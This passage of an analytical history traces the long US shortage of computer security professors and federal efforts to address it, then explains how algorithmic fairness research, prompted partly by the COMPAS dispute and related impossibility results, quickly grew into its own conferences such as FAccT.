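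Students also struggled to get data and equipment. To recognise an attack spread across many networks, researchers needed millions of records of normal and abnormal activity, but companies and government agencies considered their records too sensitive to share. Researchers couldn't use artificial records because nobody yet had a valid model of what real ones looked like. They also had no test network large enough for experiments. In 1997, Bishop's group wanted to build tools that could find weaknesses in any type of computer, but had only two types to test them on.

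A surge in undergraduate enrolment then took up much of the time security professors had. Many told Spafford that they often had to teach basic computing courses unrelated to security. Departments also ran out of space, and security groups took over storage closets and broke fire codes to house their equipment and students.

Spafford's final complaint was about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers often need to break a lock to find out how good it is. Spafford said some faculty had been threatened with lawsuits for publishing their research, and he had cut back his own work on computer forensics because he feared arrest or a lawsuit. These threats may have discouraged people choosing a topic in 2001, but they can't explain the 1997 figures, and most students who graduated by 2001 would have started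 before the law passed. In 1997, Spafford also didn't mention teaching loads or access to data, so the evidence that they held the field back earlier in the decade is weak.

### How much can one witness establish?

Nearly all of these figures come from Spafford, who ran the largest of the centres and was asking Congress for money. Two computing associations endorsed his 2001 statement, but their members would also have benefited from more funding. Bishop's 1997 talk doesn't independently confirm the figures, because he took them from Spafford and added only that seven of the 16 PhDs came from Davis.

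Spafford's choice of universities is a bigger problem. The 2001 list omits MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, although four years earlier Bishop had named MIT and Carnegie Mellon among the universities with security groups. It also omits Milwaukee, once one of the four centres. The gaps may partly reflect who answered Spafford's request, or how he defined the field, since he told the committee that information security is not the same as cryptography. These gaps matter especially for s, because graduates of the most prestigious departments probably had the best chance of becoming professors.

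The missing universities matter less for the claim that security PhDs were rare. If they had produced as many as the 23 on the list, the total would still have been only about 13 a year, against roughly 1,100 computing doctorates a year in the mid-1990s. A broader definition of a security PhD could raise the count more. Internet News' *Experts See Shortfall in Cybersecurity Research* reports a later estimate by Spafford of 50 to 60 PhDs a year across all fields related to computer security.

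William Wulf, a professor at the University of Virginia and president of the National Academy of Engineering, testified alongside Spafford in 2001. Nextgov's *More cybersecurity study 'crucial'* (2001) reports his estimate that only 100 to 200 people were doing serious security research. (Nextgov also reports that Spafford found 23 PhDs at 24 universities, but his written statement and Computerworld's *Security experts* both give 20 at 23.) Wulf's range fits with about 80 professors at Spafford's universities plus others elsewhere, though he may have been counting researchers in industry too. He wasn't a neutral witness, since his university was on Spafford's list and he told the committee, "First and foremost, we need money" (Route Fifty, *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say*, 2001).

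Spafford also told the committee that only a few dozen faculty in the country had a significant background in security research. This is hard to reconcile with 80 people working on it at 23 universities, unless many of them had come from other areas. If they had, it would support the calculation from the 1997 figures, in which the field depended on researchers who switched to it.

Wulf attributed the shortage to the fact that no federal agency regarded basic security research as its responsibility. Agencies therefore paid for small, sporadic projects, and researchers kept using assumptions from 1960s mainframes, such as the idea that a strong perimeter would keep attackers out. According to Computerworld's *Experts*, he thought the field needed steady funding more than a lot of it, because few researchers will start a project unless they know they can afford to finish it. That makes unreliable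 funding the best supported of Spafford's causes, while the pay figures for security graduates come only from Spafford's laboratory.

### What Spafford asked for

In 1997 Spafford proposed five measures that he thought would cost a total of $20–25 million a year. He wanted scholarships or forgivable loans to attract graduate students to security and help people already working in computing retrain. He thought training even a hundred more people a year would be a huge increase.

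He also wanted awards for new PhDs who became professors. Students would win one before they graduated, but could use it only if they went straight into a tenure-track post and stayed on the faculty for a minimum number of years. The money would help them start their research. It might also have made them easier to hire, since a department with no interest in security could still want a colleague who arrived with funding.

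But an award can't create a faculty position or a PhD, so the awards could work only alongside the scholarships. If the awards had persuaded half of the centres' graduates to become professors, the group of 25 faculty would have gained 1.6 members a year, lost 0.75, and doubled in about twenty years. Even if every graduate had become a professor, there would have been only about three new professors a year in the whole country.

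Spafford also proposed long-term support for the existing centres, new programmes at other universities, and more funding and staff from industry. His own laboratory stood to gain a lot from support for existing centres, but he had good reason to worry about them. He told the subcommittee that losing one senior professor would effectively dissolve most of them. None had reached institutionalisation, the point at which a field's posts, venues, courses and funding no longer depend on particular founders or donors.

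Bishop put more weight on research funding. In *Academia and Education in Information Security* (2000), he objected that the government's plans for security education consisted mostly of training people to protect existing systems. He argued that funding basic research would produce more research faculty, who could then bring the subject to universities that didn't teach it.

Spafford moved in the same direction. In 1997 he wanted the centres' long-term support to pay mainly for staff and equipment, because he thought professors could already compete for research grants from many federal programmes. In 2001 he urged Congress to consider expanding NIST's research programme instead of cutting it.

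## Did federal programmes after 1998 end the shortage of security professors?

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government started several programmes to train more security specialists. American universities produced about seven security PhDs in 2001 and were producing 50 to 60 a year by 2009. Security also became one of the areas where departments most often wanted to hire, but there were still too few candidates for the posts. One programme trained students for government jobs, another gave universities a title but no money, and Congress provided only part of the money it had authorised for research.

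In *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, Spafford (2009) traces three programmes to his earlier suggestions: the Centers of Academic Excellence, the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, and Cyber Trust. Only Cyber Trust funded much research.

### A title for universities and scholarships for students

The NSA launched the Centers of Academic Excellence in 1998. Universities submitted their security courses, and those whose courses matched federal training standards received a title they could advertise to students, but no money. Spafford complained that the scheme had become a certificate for smaller colleges. In 2009, about 60 institutions with security courses but no notable research group held the title, while Purdue and MIT did not.

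A college that wanted the title needed someone to teach the courses, so the scheme probably increased demand for security faculty without training any. NIST's *Cybersecurity Educators Wanted* (2024) studied the resulting shortage and found that the designated colleges were still struggling to find teachers 25 years later.

CyberCorps did pay people, through National Science Foundation (NSF) grants that approved universities used to cover students' tuition and expenses and pay them a stipend. In return, graduates had to work for the federal government for at least two years or repay the support. The scheme supported more than 1,000 students at 30 campuses in its first seven years, and most of them went into federal service. Spafford considered this a success on a small scale, at about four recruits per campus per year. But the scheme was meant to produce government employees, and a student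 who finished a master's degree on a scholarship owed an agency two years of work at the age when many future professors begin a doctorate.

From 2000 the Department of Defense gave security professors money to hire postdocs who had trained in other subjects. This was closer to what the field needed and encouraged researchers to move into security, but the department ended the programme in 2003.

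### $903 million on paper

In November 2002 President Bush signed the largest of the new measures, the U.S. Congress' *Cyber Security Research and Development Act* (2002), which authorised about $903 million over five years. The Act states that the field had too few outstanding researchers and too little long-term research funding. Spafford and Wulf had told the House almost exactly the same thing a year earlier.

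| Programme | Authorised for 2003–2007 | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|
| NSF research grants | $233 million | Researchers and their students |
| NSF research centres | $144 million | Universities and non-profit institutes |
| NSF course development | $95 million | Bachelor's and master's programmes |
| NSF doctoral traineeships | $90 million | Doctoral students, for up to three years |
| NSF faculty development | $25 million | Doctoral students who planned to become professors |
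| NSF technical education | $6 million | Mainly two-year colleges |
| NIST programmes | about $310 million | Mostly partnerships between universities and companies |

The faculty development programme was the only one designed to produce professors, and it accounted for less than 3% of the total. It worked like a forgivable loan. A doctoral student would receive tuition, fees and $25,000 a year for up to five years, and would have to repay all of it after graduating. But the university would cancel 20% of the debt for each academic year the graduate worked as a full-time faculty member, so five years would clear it.

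For a student who took all five years of support, each year as a professor would cancel a year's tuition plus $25,000. That would have covered most of the roughly $32,000 gap between an assistant professor's pay and the industry salaries Spafford's PhDs were getting in 1997. But any full-time faculty job counted, including one outside security or off the tenure track. The scheme also gave departments no reason to hire the graduate, unlike the research awards Spafford had proposed in 1997.

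Spafford later estimated that putting one student through a PhD often cost more than $250,000, so $25 million would have paid for fewer than 100 students. That is still a lot for such a small field. By his count, US universities produced fewer than 400 security PhDs in the decade to 2009, and fewer than half of those who stayed in the country went into academia.

The faculty programme probably never operated on this scale. A statute that authorises funds only permits the spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately, usually every year. Before Bush signed the Act, Nextgov's *Bill pushes security, but no money so far* reported that the bill's sponsors were already lobbying for the funds. Spafford's list of programmes that grew out of his suggestions doesn't include faculty traineeships, although they closely resembled one of his ideas.

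### What Congress provided

Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science and had co-sponsored the Act, called the responsible agencies to a hearing in May 2003. According to the briefing paper in the committee's *Cyber Security Research and Development* (2003), NSF's security research programmes received $28 million for 2003, although the Act authorised $47 million for research grants and centres that year. The White House requested $35 million for 2004, while the Act authorised $64 million.

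NIST did worse, as it had no money to start the partnerships between universities and companies, the largest single item in the Act. The Act also allowed NIST to offer fellowships to senior researchers who wanted to move into security from other fields, but the White House requested no money for them. The Defense Department's retraining programme ended the same year, so the government was giving up on both of its direct attempts to bring researchers into security from other fields.

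The gap probably widened after that, because the authorised sums rose every year. According to Route Fifty's *Advisory panel recommends more federal R&D spending* (2005), NSF's main security programme had a budget of $30 million in early 2005, while the Act authorised $82 million for grants and centres that year. If NSF had spent about $30 million a year on security research, the five-year total would have been about $150 million, or 40% of the $377 million authorised for grants and centres. Even if the budget had doubled by 2007, the total would have been only about half the authorised amount.

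Cuts at DARPA more than cancelled out whatever NSF gained. DARPA's spending on security research fell from about $90 million in 2000 to $30 million in 2003, partly because the agency was shifting towards classified work on attacking other countries' computers. That drop was more than twice NSF's whole security research budget. Government laboratories and contractors do most classified research and seldom share the results, so this work is of little use to a doctoral student who needs to publish a thesis.

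Boehlert said the response to the Act was "not nearly enough". Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the committee, was more cautious. He pointed out that nobody had good data on the size of the threat, which made it hard to say how much research the country needed. He also thought it was a poor strategy to train people and hope they would find jobs. That worry proved unfounded for security professors, because departments soon had more posts than candidates.

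### Cyber Trust

NSF announced Cyber Trust in December 2003. Government Executive's *NSF unveils new cybersecurity research initiative* describes it as partly a response to the Act. Some of its $30 million came from an existing NSF programme on trusted computing.

The programme funded university research that professors proposed and other experts reviewed. Under the *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation* from the National Science Foundation (NSF), awards to a single professor or small group would average $150,000 a year for up to three years. Larger teams could get up to $750,000 a year, also for up to three years, and a few centres could get $1–2 million a year for five years. Every proposal had to include some education or training. NSF was particularly interested in "fresh starts" by researchers developing new expertise, so a professor from another specialty could use a grant to move into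 security.

Cyber Trust was the federal programme most likely to produce professors, because professors could spend its grants on doctoral students. But a typical small grant was $450,000 over three years. By Spafford's estimate of the cost of a PhD, that would pay for fewer than two, and the students would need another grant before they finished. He also estimated that the programme could fund perhaps less than 15% of the proposals it received. A professor whose proposals were rejected twice might well take fewer students or choose another subject.

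Cyber Trust also did little for the fragile centres that Spafford had described in 1997. One of the original four had dissolved soon after he testified, as its professors left and its university's support declined. His own centre at Purdue had never received federal money for its core staff and depended on gifts from companies. Even so, by 2009 he counted about a dozen major research centres and perhaps two dozen smaller groups. NSF later renamed Cyber Trust as Trustworthy Computing and then as Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace.

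### How many PhDs and professors?

The available counts show substantial growth between 2001 and about 2010, but little evidence of growth in PhDs since then. The counts measure different things.

| Date | Security PhDs a year | Faculty | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 3 | a few score | Spafford; PhDs from four centres only |
| 2001 | about 7 | about 80 | Spafford; 23 universities |
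| 2003 | about 7 | | NSF, in the House Committee on Science briefing |
| 2005 | | fewer than 250 | PITAC; US universities |
| 2007–08 | at least 53 | | Zweben; graduates who took jobs in North America |
| 2009 | 50–60 | | Spafford; all fields related to computer security |
| 2008–2011 | about 95 | | Taulbee Survey; average over about three years |
| Recent | 79 | | Taulbee Survey; 4% of computing doctorates |

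NSF's figure for 2003 matches Spafford's 2001 count of 20 PhDs in three years, so it was probably the same count and omitted the same universities.

The 2005 estimate comes from the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), a panel of outside experts. Its report *Cyber Security* estimated that US universities had fewer than 250 active specialists, many of whom lacked formal training or much professional experience in the field. Spafford sat on the committee, so its estimate isn't an independent check on his figures.

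New PhDs can't explain much of the difference between about 80 professors in 2001 and up to 250 four years later. At seven a year, universities would have produced fewer than 30 security PhDs in those four years, and many of those graduates would have gone to companies. Most of the additional professors must have moved from other fields or worked at universities missing from Spafford's list. PITAC's remark about training also suggests that many had switched fields.

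PITAC wanted the government to double the number of academic specialists by 2010, but far too few people were earning security PhDs for that. Internet News reports Spafford's 2009 estimate of where the 50 to 60 new PhDs a year would go. He expected 10 to 15 to return home because of US visa rules, about half of the rest to join companies, and around 20 to go to universities or the government. Even if all 20 had become professors every year, and 4% of existing professors had left annually, a group of 250 would have grown to only about 300 in five years. Fewer probably became professors. Zweben's table, for example, shows only eight security graduates going straight into tenure-track posts in 2007–08.

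The two counts from around 2010 differ by more than a third. Spafford's written testimony excludes people who worked mainly on cryptology, while the Taulbee Survey includes Canada and uses the specialty each department chose for its graduates. The average of 95 is also approximate, because it is calculated by treating the survey's 287 security PhDs for 2008–2011 as three years of graduates.

The count of 79 that CAE Community cited in 2025 suggests that output had stopped growing, but it could be an undercount because not every department responds. The National Academies give an average response rate of 73% for US institutions, while 62% of all invited departments responded in 2025. Shares are safer to compare than totals, and security's share rose from 5.2% to 6.2% and then fell to 4%.

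There is another reason to doubt the survey's count of 79 security PhDs. If security professors graduated students at the median rate for computing, about 0.45 each a year, 79 PhDs in a year would imply only about 175 professors. That is hard to believe after twenty years of hiring, since PITAC estimated that there were up to 250 in 2005. Either the survey misses many security theses or security professors supervise unusually few students.

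The Computing Research Association recorded 2,198 computing doctorates for 2025 from the 109 departments that reported awards. If 4% were still in security, that would be about 88 doctorates.

Cyber Trust probably contributed little to the first jump in security PhDs. NSF awarded the first Cyber Trust grants in 2004, and a computing doctorate usually takes at least five years, so most people who graduated in 2007–08 had started before the programme existed. Some may have used its grants to finish, but DARPA's spending in the late 1990s, established professors' moves into security and wider definitions of the field are at least as likely to explain the increase. Cyber Trust and its successors probably did more to keep the number of PhDs near its new level.

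### What departments advertised

The best evidence on demand comes from Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who has studied job advertisements every year since the 2015 hiring season. He collects them from four job sites and a mailing list between August and mid-November, and keeps only those for tenured and tenure-track posts in departments that include computer science.

Wills then divides each post equally among the areas listed in the advertisement. One post listing four areas adds a quarter of a post to each, while three posts in security alone add three to security. When an advertisement mentions "multiple positions" without giving a number, he counts four at a top-100 US graduate department and three elsewhere. His security category also includes privacy, cryptography and digital forensics.

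In the first edition, Wills found that departments were investing most in security, big data, and systems and networking. Security accounted for about 18% of advertised posts in 2024, about the same as in the previous five years. The number of institutions advertising had grown from 223 in 2015 to 423, so a steady share meant many more security posts.

Security accounted for 18% of posts in 2024 but only 13% of all mentions of areas in advertisements. This means that departments tended to advertise posts specifically for security rather than include it in a long list of specialties. A department that lists only security probably has a course that none of its current staff can teach, whereas one that lists seven areas will take the best person it can find in any of them.

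Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* puts security's share at 21% of 588 posts for 2026. The article appears on a recruitment site and doesn't name its source, so it deserves less weight than Wills's own reports. But the drop of a third that it reports since 2024 does match the 879 posts given for that year in the body of Wills's report (the abstract gives 865). On these figures, security's share rose while its number of posts fell from about 158 to about 123.

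### Why posts outnumbered PhDs for so long

Wills bases the percentages on the 640 posts for which departments named an area. Of those posts, about 115 were for security professors for 2024. Of the 79 new PhDs in the recent Taulbee count, 51 went to industry, which left at most 28 for universities, government and everything else. There were roughly four posts for every new PhD who might have taken one.

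Postdocs and foreign PhDs narrow this gap. Professors who change universities do too, but each leaves a vacancy that the old department may advertise, so a few professors changing jobs can generate many advertisements without adding anyone to the field. Colleges that fail to hire also often advertise again the next year.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the shortage lasted more than twenty years. A shortage usually raises wages and draws people in, but the demand for security professors and the supply of them depended on different budgets. Departments wanted professors because undergraduates and employers wanted security courses, and universities paid for those posts largely from tuition and state funding. The number of doctoral students depended mostly on research grants, so a department could advertise for a security professor every year without adding a place for a doctoral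 student in security.

Many of the posts were also at institutions that don't train PhDs. In Wills's 2024 data, institutions whose highest computing degree is a bachelor's or master's offered 39% of all the posts, and security was the area they sought most. In 2009 Spafford thought that perhaps only a few hundred of the thousands of US colleges taught the basics of computer security, usually as an optional course. Each college that added the course could become another employer competing for the same small group of candidates.

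The National Academies identify AI and security as the areas in which the computing industry most wants people with PhDs today. But security loses about the same share of its PhDs to industry as computing does overall. The 51 out of 79 security PhDs who went to industry make up 65%, compared with 62% of all US computing PhDs with known jobs in 2025. The field's main problem was still that it produced few PhDs.

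The NSA's scheme encouraged colleges to teach security, and CyberCorps paid for more students to study it, so both made more work for professors. Federal programmes could instead have helped by paying for many more doctoral students or by helping existing professors change fields. Spafford asked for CyberCorps to expand, but he also told the Senate that doctoral programmes would need time to grow and that students and faculty would leave if support was unsteady.

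### New schools and state-built centres

Some US universities responded to the demand by hiring in groups. CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute, drew up a plan for eight faculty hires. A single hire gives a department someone to teach the security course, but a group of eight can also share equipment, supervise students together and carry on if a senior colleague leaves. Georgia Tech went further in 2020 and opened a School of Cybersecurity and Privacy within its College of Computing, so its security researchers no longer need to persuade colleagues in databases or graphics that the next post should be in security. Both universities already had strong security groups, and a college with one security specialist would find it much harder to follow them.

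In 2011, Germany's federal research ministry funded a new research centre, CISPA, at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. In 2019 CISPA joined the Helmholtz Association, a group of large national research institutes that normally receive 90% of their core funding from the federal government and 10% from their home state. CISPA can use this money to hire its own tenure-track researchers, who don't need to win a grant before they can take on a student. Doctoral students still get their degrees from a university. This funding is close to the stable support for centres that Spafford requested in 1997, although it concentrates a lot of the country's investment in one small city.

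The United Kingdom spread its support more widely. In 2012 the intelligence agency GCHQ and the main public funder of engineering research recognised eight universities as Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, and they later added others. This scheme assessed research, including the number of active researchers and doctoral students, whereas the NSA's similarly named scheme had started by assessing courses. Recognition brought little money, but the government also paid for doctoral training centres at Oxford and at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London. Each centre admitted a group of security students every year, and their funding didn't depend on whether a particular professor had won a grant.

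### Cuts since 2025

American universities have recently become less able to hire. Harvard paused faculty and staff hiring in March 2025, and several other research universities announced freezes. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, the number of tenure-track computing professors fell at every rank in 2025, for the first time since at least 2020. The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% but was still 20% higher than five years earlier. These figures cover all of computing, and the number of security professors may have fallen less if security's share of advertised posts did rise.

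The supply of new researchers is also at risk. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Such a proposal can make universities more cautious about admitting doctoral students, even if Congress doesn't approve it. The Association of American Universities reports that changes in US immigration policy have made international students feel less welcome. That matters a lot in computing, where foreign students earned at least half of US and Canadian computer science doctorates in 2025.

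New doctoral enrolment in computer science fell by 15% that year among departments that report consistently, according to the Computing Research Association. The number of doctorates awarded still reached a record, because large groups admitted earlier in the decade were finishing. Any effect on the supply of security professors will therefore appear only around 2030 or later.

The cuts affected CyberCorps students sooner, because the federal government froze most civilian hiring in January 2025 and the students still had to find government jobs or repay their scholarships. Meanwhile, departments told the Computing Research Association that they expected to hire assistant professors equal to about 11.5% of their current number within a year.

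## How did fairness research become a field with its own conferences so quickly?

Computer security researchers got their own symposium more than twelve years after the Pentagon set up its first task force on the subject, and the symposium took several more years to become a selective conference. Fairness researchers held their first workshop in December 2014 and had a peer-reviewed conference by February 2018, a little over three years later. They could work with free public data and send papers to existing large machine learning conferences.

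### Ideas and workshops before 2016

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) sorted examples of biased software by the source of the bias. Preexisting bias comes from society, for example when designers build their own prejudices into a program. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. For example, an airline booking system that fits only a few flights on its first screen favours whichever airline it lists first. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers didn't expect. Later researchers used these terms, but the paper didn't start a field in computer science, perhaps because it gave programmers no mathematical problem to work on.

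In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork, a theorist already well known for her work on privacy, and four colleagues defined fairness as treating similar people similarly. Suppose d is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much two loan applicants differ in ways relevant to the loan. A lending system is fair if, for any two applicants, their chances of approval differ by no more than d. Two applicants with a d of 0.05 could have chances of 70% and 74%, but not 70% and 80%. The hard part is deciding how to measure d, which the paper mostly leaves to outsiders such as regulators and civil rights organisations.

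Other people were working on the subject separately. In 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published methods in a data-mining journal for removing discrimination from classifiers. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst published an article in the *California Law Review* in 2016 on how American discrimination law applied to data mining.

The workshops on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) gave these people somewhere to meet. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces them to the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Later workshops took place at ICML, its main rival, and at KDD, a data-mining conference. Much of the workshops' audience already attended these conferences, so the organisers didn't have to found a society or persuade strangers to travel to an unknown event.

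### The dispute over COMPAS

On 23 May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges and probation and parole officers were increasingly using such programs. COMPAS's estimates were based on answers to 137 questions, which either came from defendants or were filled in by staff from criminal records.

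ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that 61% of the people COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were arrested within the next two years. The program was wrong about black and white defendants roughly equally often, but in different ways. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, also from ProPublica, reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a higher-risk rating to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. White defendants who reoffended were also more likely to have received a low rating than black defendants who did.

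Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis but refused to share its calculations, which it called proprietary (Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* records both responses). It argued that black and white defendants with high-risk ratings reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica had measured something different, which was how many of the people who did not reoffend had been wrongly rated as risky.

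### Why both sides could be right

Within five months, researchers had proved that a program usually can't pass both tests. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) appeared online in September 2016, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) followed that October. The researchers worked separately and reached related results.

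A numerical example illustrates Chouldechova's result. Suppose two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. These percentages are the groups' base rates. A program labels some people in each group as high risk. Its precision is the share of those people who reoffend, and its true-positive rate is the share of all reoffenders it labels as high risk. Suppose both measures are 60% in each group.

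| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The program correctly labels 300 people in group A as high-risk. For its precision to be 60%, those 300 must make up 60% of everyone it labels high-risk, so it labels 500 people and is wrong about 200. The same arithmetic gives 120 wrong labels in group B. But group A has only 500 people who won't reoffend, while group B has 700. The false-positive rate, the share of these people who are labeled high-risk, is therefore 40% in group A and about 17% in group B. Someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly labeled in group A as in group B, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups.

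The general formula, with p as the base rate, is:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

If precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups but p is different, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the program never labels anyone wrongly. A designer can equalise them only by giving up equal precision or equal true-positive rates. For example, wrongly labelling 280 people in group B instead of 120 would raise the false-positive rate there to 40%, but precision in that group would fall to 39%. A judge would then have good reason to take the label less seriously for defendants from group B.

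Kleinberg and his co-authors studied scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no labels, and they set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Reoffenders should have the same average score, x, in both groups, and everyone else should have the same average score, y, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, the share of its members who reoffend, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = p(1 − x)/(1 − p). If the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and x is 0.6 in both, y has to be 0.4 in group A and about 0.17 in group B, so the last condition fails. A program can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

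Neither proof establishes whether COMPAS was fair. Both take the base rates as given, but ProPublica's data recorded arrests, not crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The proofs also don't settle which condition a court should give up. That is a question for lawyers and philosophers, and several took it up. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, published *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* in her university's law review in 2020.

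### Research that needed little money

Chouldechova's result can be proved in a few lines of algebra, and Manish Raghavan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, was a doctoral student at the time. ProPublica had put its data online, so a student with a laptop could think of a new definition of fairness and test it on the records of real defendants. Security researchers in the 1990s had struggled to get either data or equipment.

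The published papers also suggest that the research was cheap. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined all 224 papers and abstracts from the first four years of the field's main conference. It identified 75 that used an existing dataset and only 23 that used original real-world data. Of the 75 papers, 14 used Adult Income (from US census records), 13 used COMPAS, and eight used a set of German credit records.

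The Adult Income and German credit datasets had been free to download since the 1990s, so a lack of data can't have held the field back. COMPAS probably mattered more because its errors could affect whether a person went to jail, which made the problem easier to explain to a journalist, a dean or a prospective student.

The mathematics also made it easy for established researchers to switch to fairness. As with cryptography in the 1970s, theorists could use familiar tools, and colleagues could check their proofs without knowing anything about courts.

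The field would probably have had a conference without ProPublica's report on COMPAS, but perhaps a later and smaller one. The FAT/ML workshops started about a year and a half before the report. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS in 2016 and became one of the field's most cited papers. It proposed that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group, and it tested its method on credit scores rather than COMPAS scores.

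### From FAT* to FAccT

The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. It was called FAT* for short, pronounced "fat star". Programmers use an asterisk to mean "anything", and "Critical reflections on FAT* 2018", an essay by a participant, says the one in the name meant that the conference covered more than the earlier workshops. The essay adds that many of the committee chairs were law professors.

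According to the press release, still on FAccT's website, the conference would have more than 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Two of the people running it were assistant professors: Barocas, by then at Cornell, and Sorelle Friedler at Haverford, a college that doesn't award PhDs. Assistant professors are usually under pressure to publish, and organising a conference takes a lot of time. But a committee of 46 researchers selected the papers, and foundations and technology companies paid for the event.

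One of the two best-paper awards went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair. The other went to a paper by Chouldechova and colleagues that examined a program that helped a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

dblp's *FAT 2018*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, shows that the papers appeared in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, a series that also publishes ICML. In 2019 the conference joined the ACM, the society whose security conference had started in 1993. Few members of a tenure committee would have heard of FAT*, but every computer scientist knows the ACM. The organisers changed the name to FAccT after the 2020 conference. FAccT says that they wanted to make it more inclusive and spent a year choosing a new name.

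The organisers sought professional recognition from early on. The first goal in the strategic plan that FAccT (2019) adopted was to be a "top-tier publication venue", and the last was to "avoid being an island" cut off from the rest of computer science. The plan was open to many disciplines but excluded research on "purely hypothetical" problems and required problems to be realistic in the near term, so a paper about the dangers of future AI systems would have been hard to publish at FAccT.

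### Growth to 2026

The conference's chairs publish submission figures in their reviews of the process. The table combines the figures from FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026) with the number of papers at the first conference.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 17 | |
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

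Most of the growth is recent. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, counted 416 papers for 2018–2022, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counted 942 up to July 2025. The two studies may have counted abstracts differently, but their figures suggest that more than half of the papers came from the three conferences after 2022. Attendance is harder to track. The best recent indication of the community's size is the membership of its main online discussion channel, which Dudy and colleagues put at 1,966.

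The number of accepted papers rose by almost half in 2026, while submissions rose by 21%. The chairs credit the quality of the submissions and a new rule that let authors revise a paper before the final decision. Reviewers accepted 109 papers without revision and sent back 304, of which they later accepted 216. Law and social science journals usually allow such revisions, so the change may have made the conference more familiar to people from those fields. But many computer scientists judge a conference by how much it rejects, and an acceptance rate of 33% looks less impressive to them than one of 24%.

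A shortage of reviewers may limit further growth. FAccT had 640 reviewers in 2026, down from almost 700 the year before, and needed nearly 2,800 reviews. Some reviewers stopped responding, and the chairs had to find emergency replacements.

### Sister conferences

Other meetings serve parts of the field. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also began in February 2018, supported by the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional society for AI researchers. It covers AI ethics more broadly than FAccT does. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* counts 833 AIES papers up to July 2025, nearly as many as FAccT had published. The Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) has served theorists since 2020.

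Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) grew out of a group of computer scientists and economists who wanted to use algorithms and market design to help disadvantaged people. It became an ACM conference in 2021. EAAMO's *Accepted Papers*, the programme of its fifth ACM conference, marks some papers as "non-archival". Their authors presented these papers without putting them in the proceedings, and could still publish them in a journal.

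FAccT offers the same choice, because an economist or a lawyer usually needs journal articles for tenure and many journals won't take a paper already published elsewhere. But only 11 of the 217 papers remaining on the 2025 programme used it. Most FAccT authors seem to work in places where a conference paper counts, or at least doesn't count against them.

### Papers in established conferences

Fairness researchers didn't have to rely on these new meetings. Laufer and colleagues mapped citations between FAT* papers from 2018–2020 and other research, then used an algorithm to sort the network into clusters on related subjects. The most cited paper came from FAT* in only three of the ten largest clusters. One of those three papers was a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial programs that identify gender from photographs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned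 women than with lighter-skinned men.

Hardt's paper on equal opportunity led another cluster, and a NeurIPS paper on sexist associations in language software led a third. The other leading papers came from venues such as conferences on cryptography and on how people use computers.

Fairness became a much safer subject for doctoral students in machine learning because they could send a new algorithm to NeurIPS and a study of its social effects to FAccT. A hiring committee that doubted a two-year-old conference could still count the NeurIPS paper, whereas security researchers in the 1970s had no equivalent established conference.

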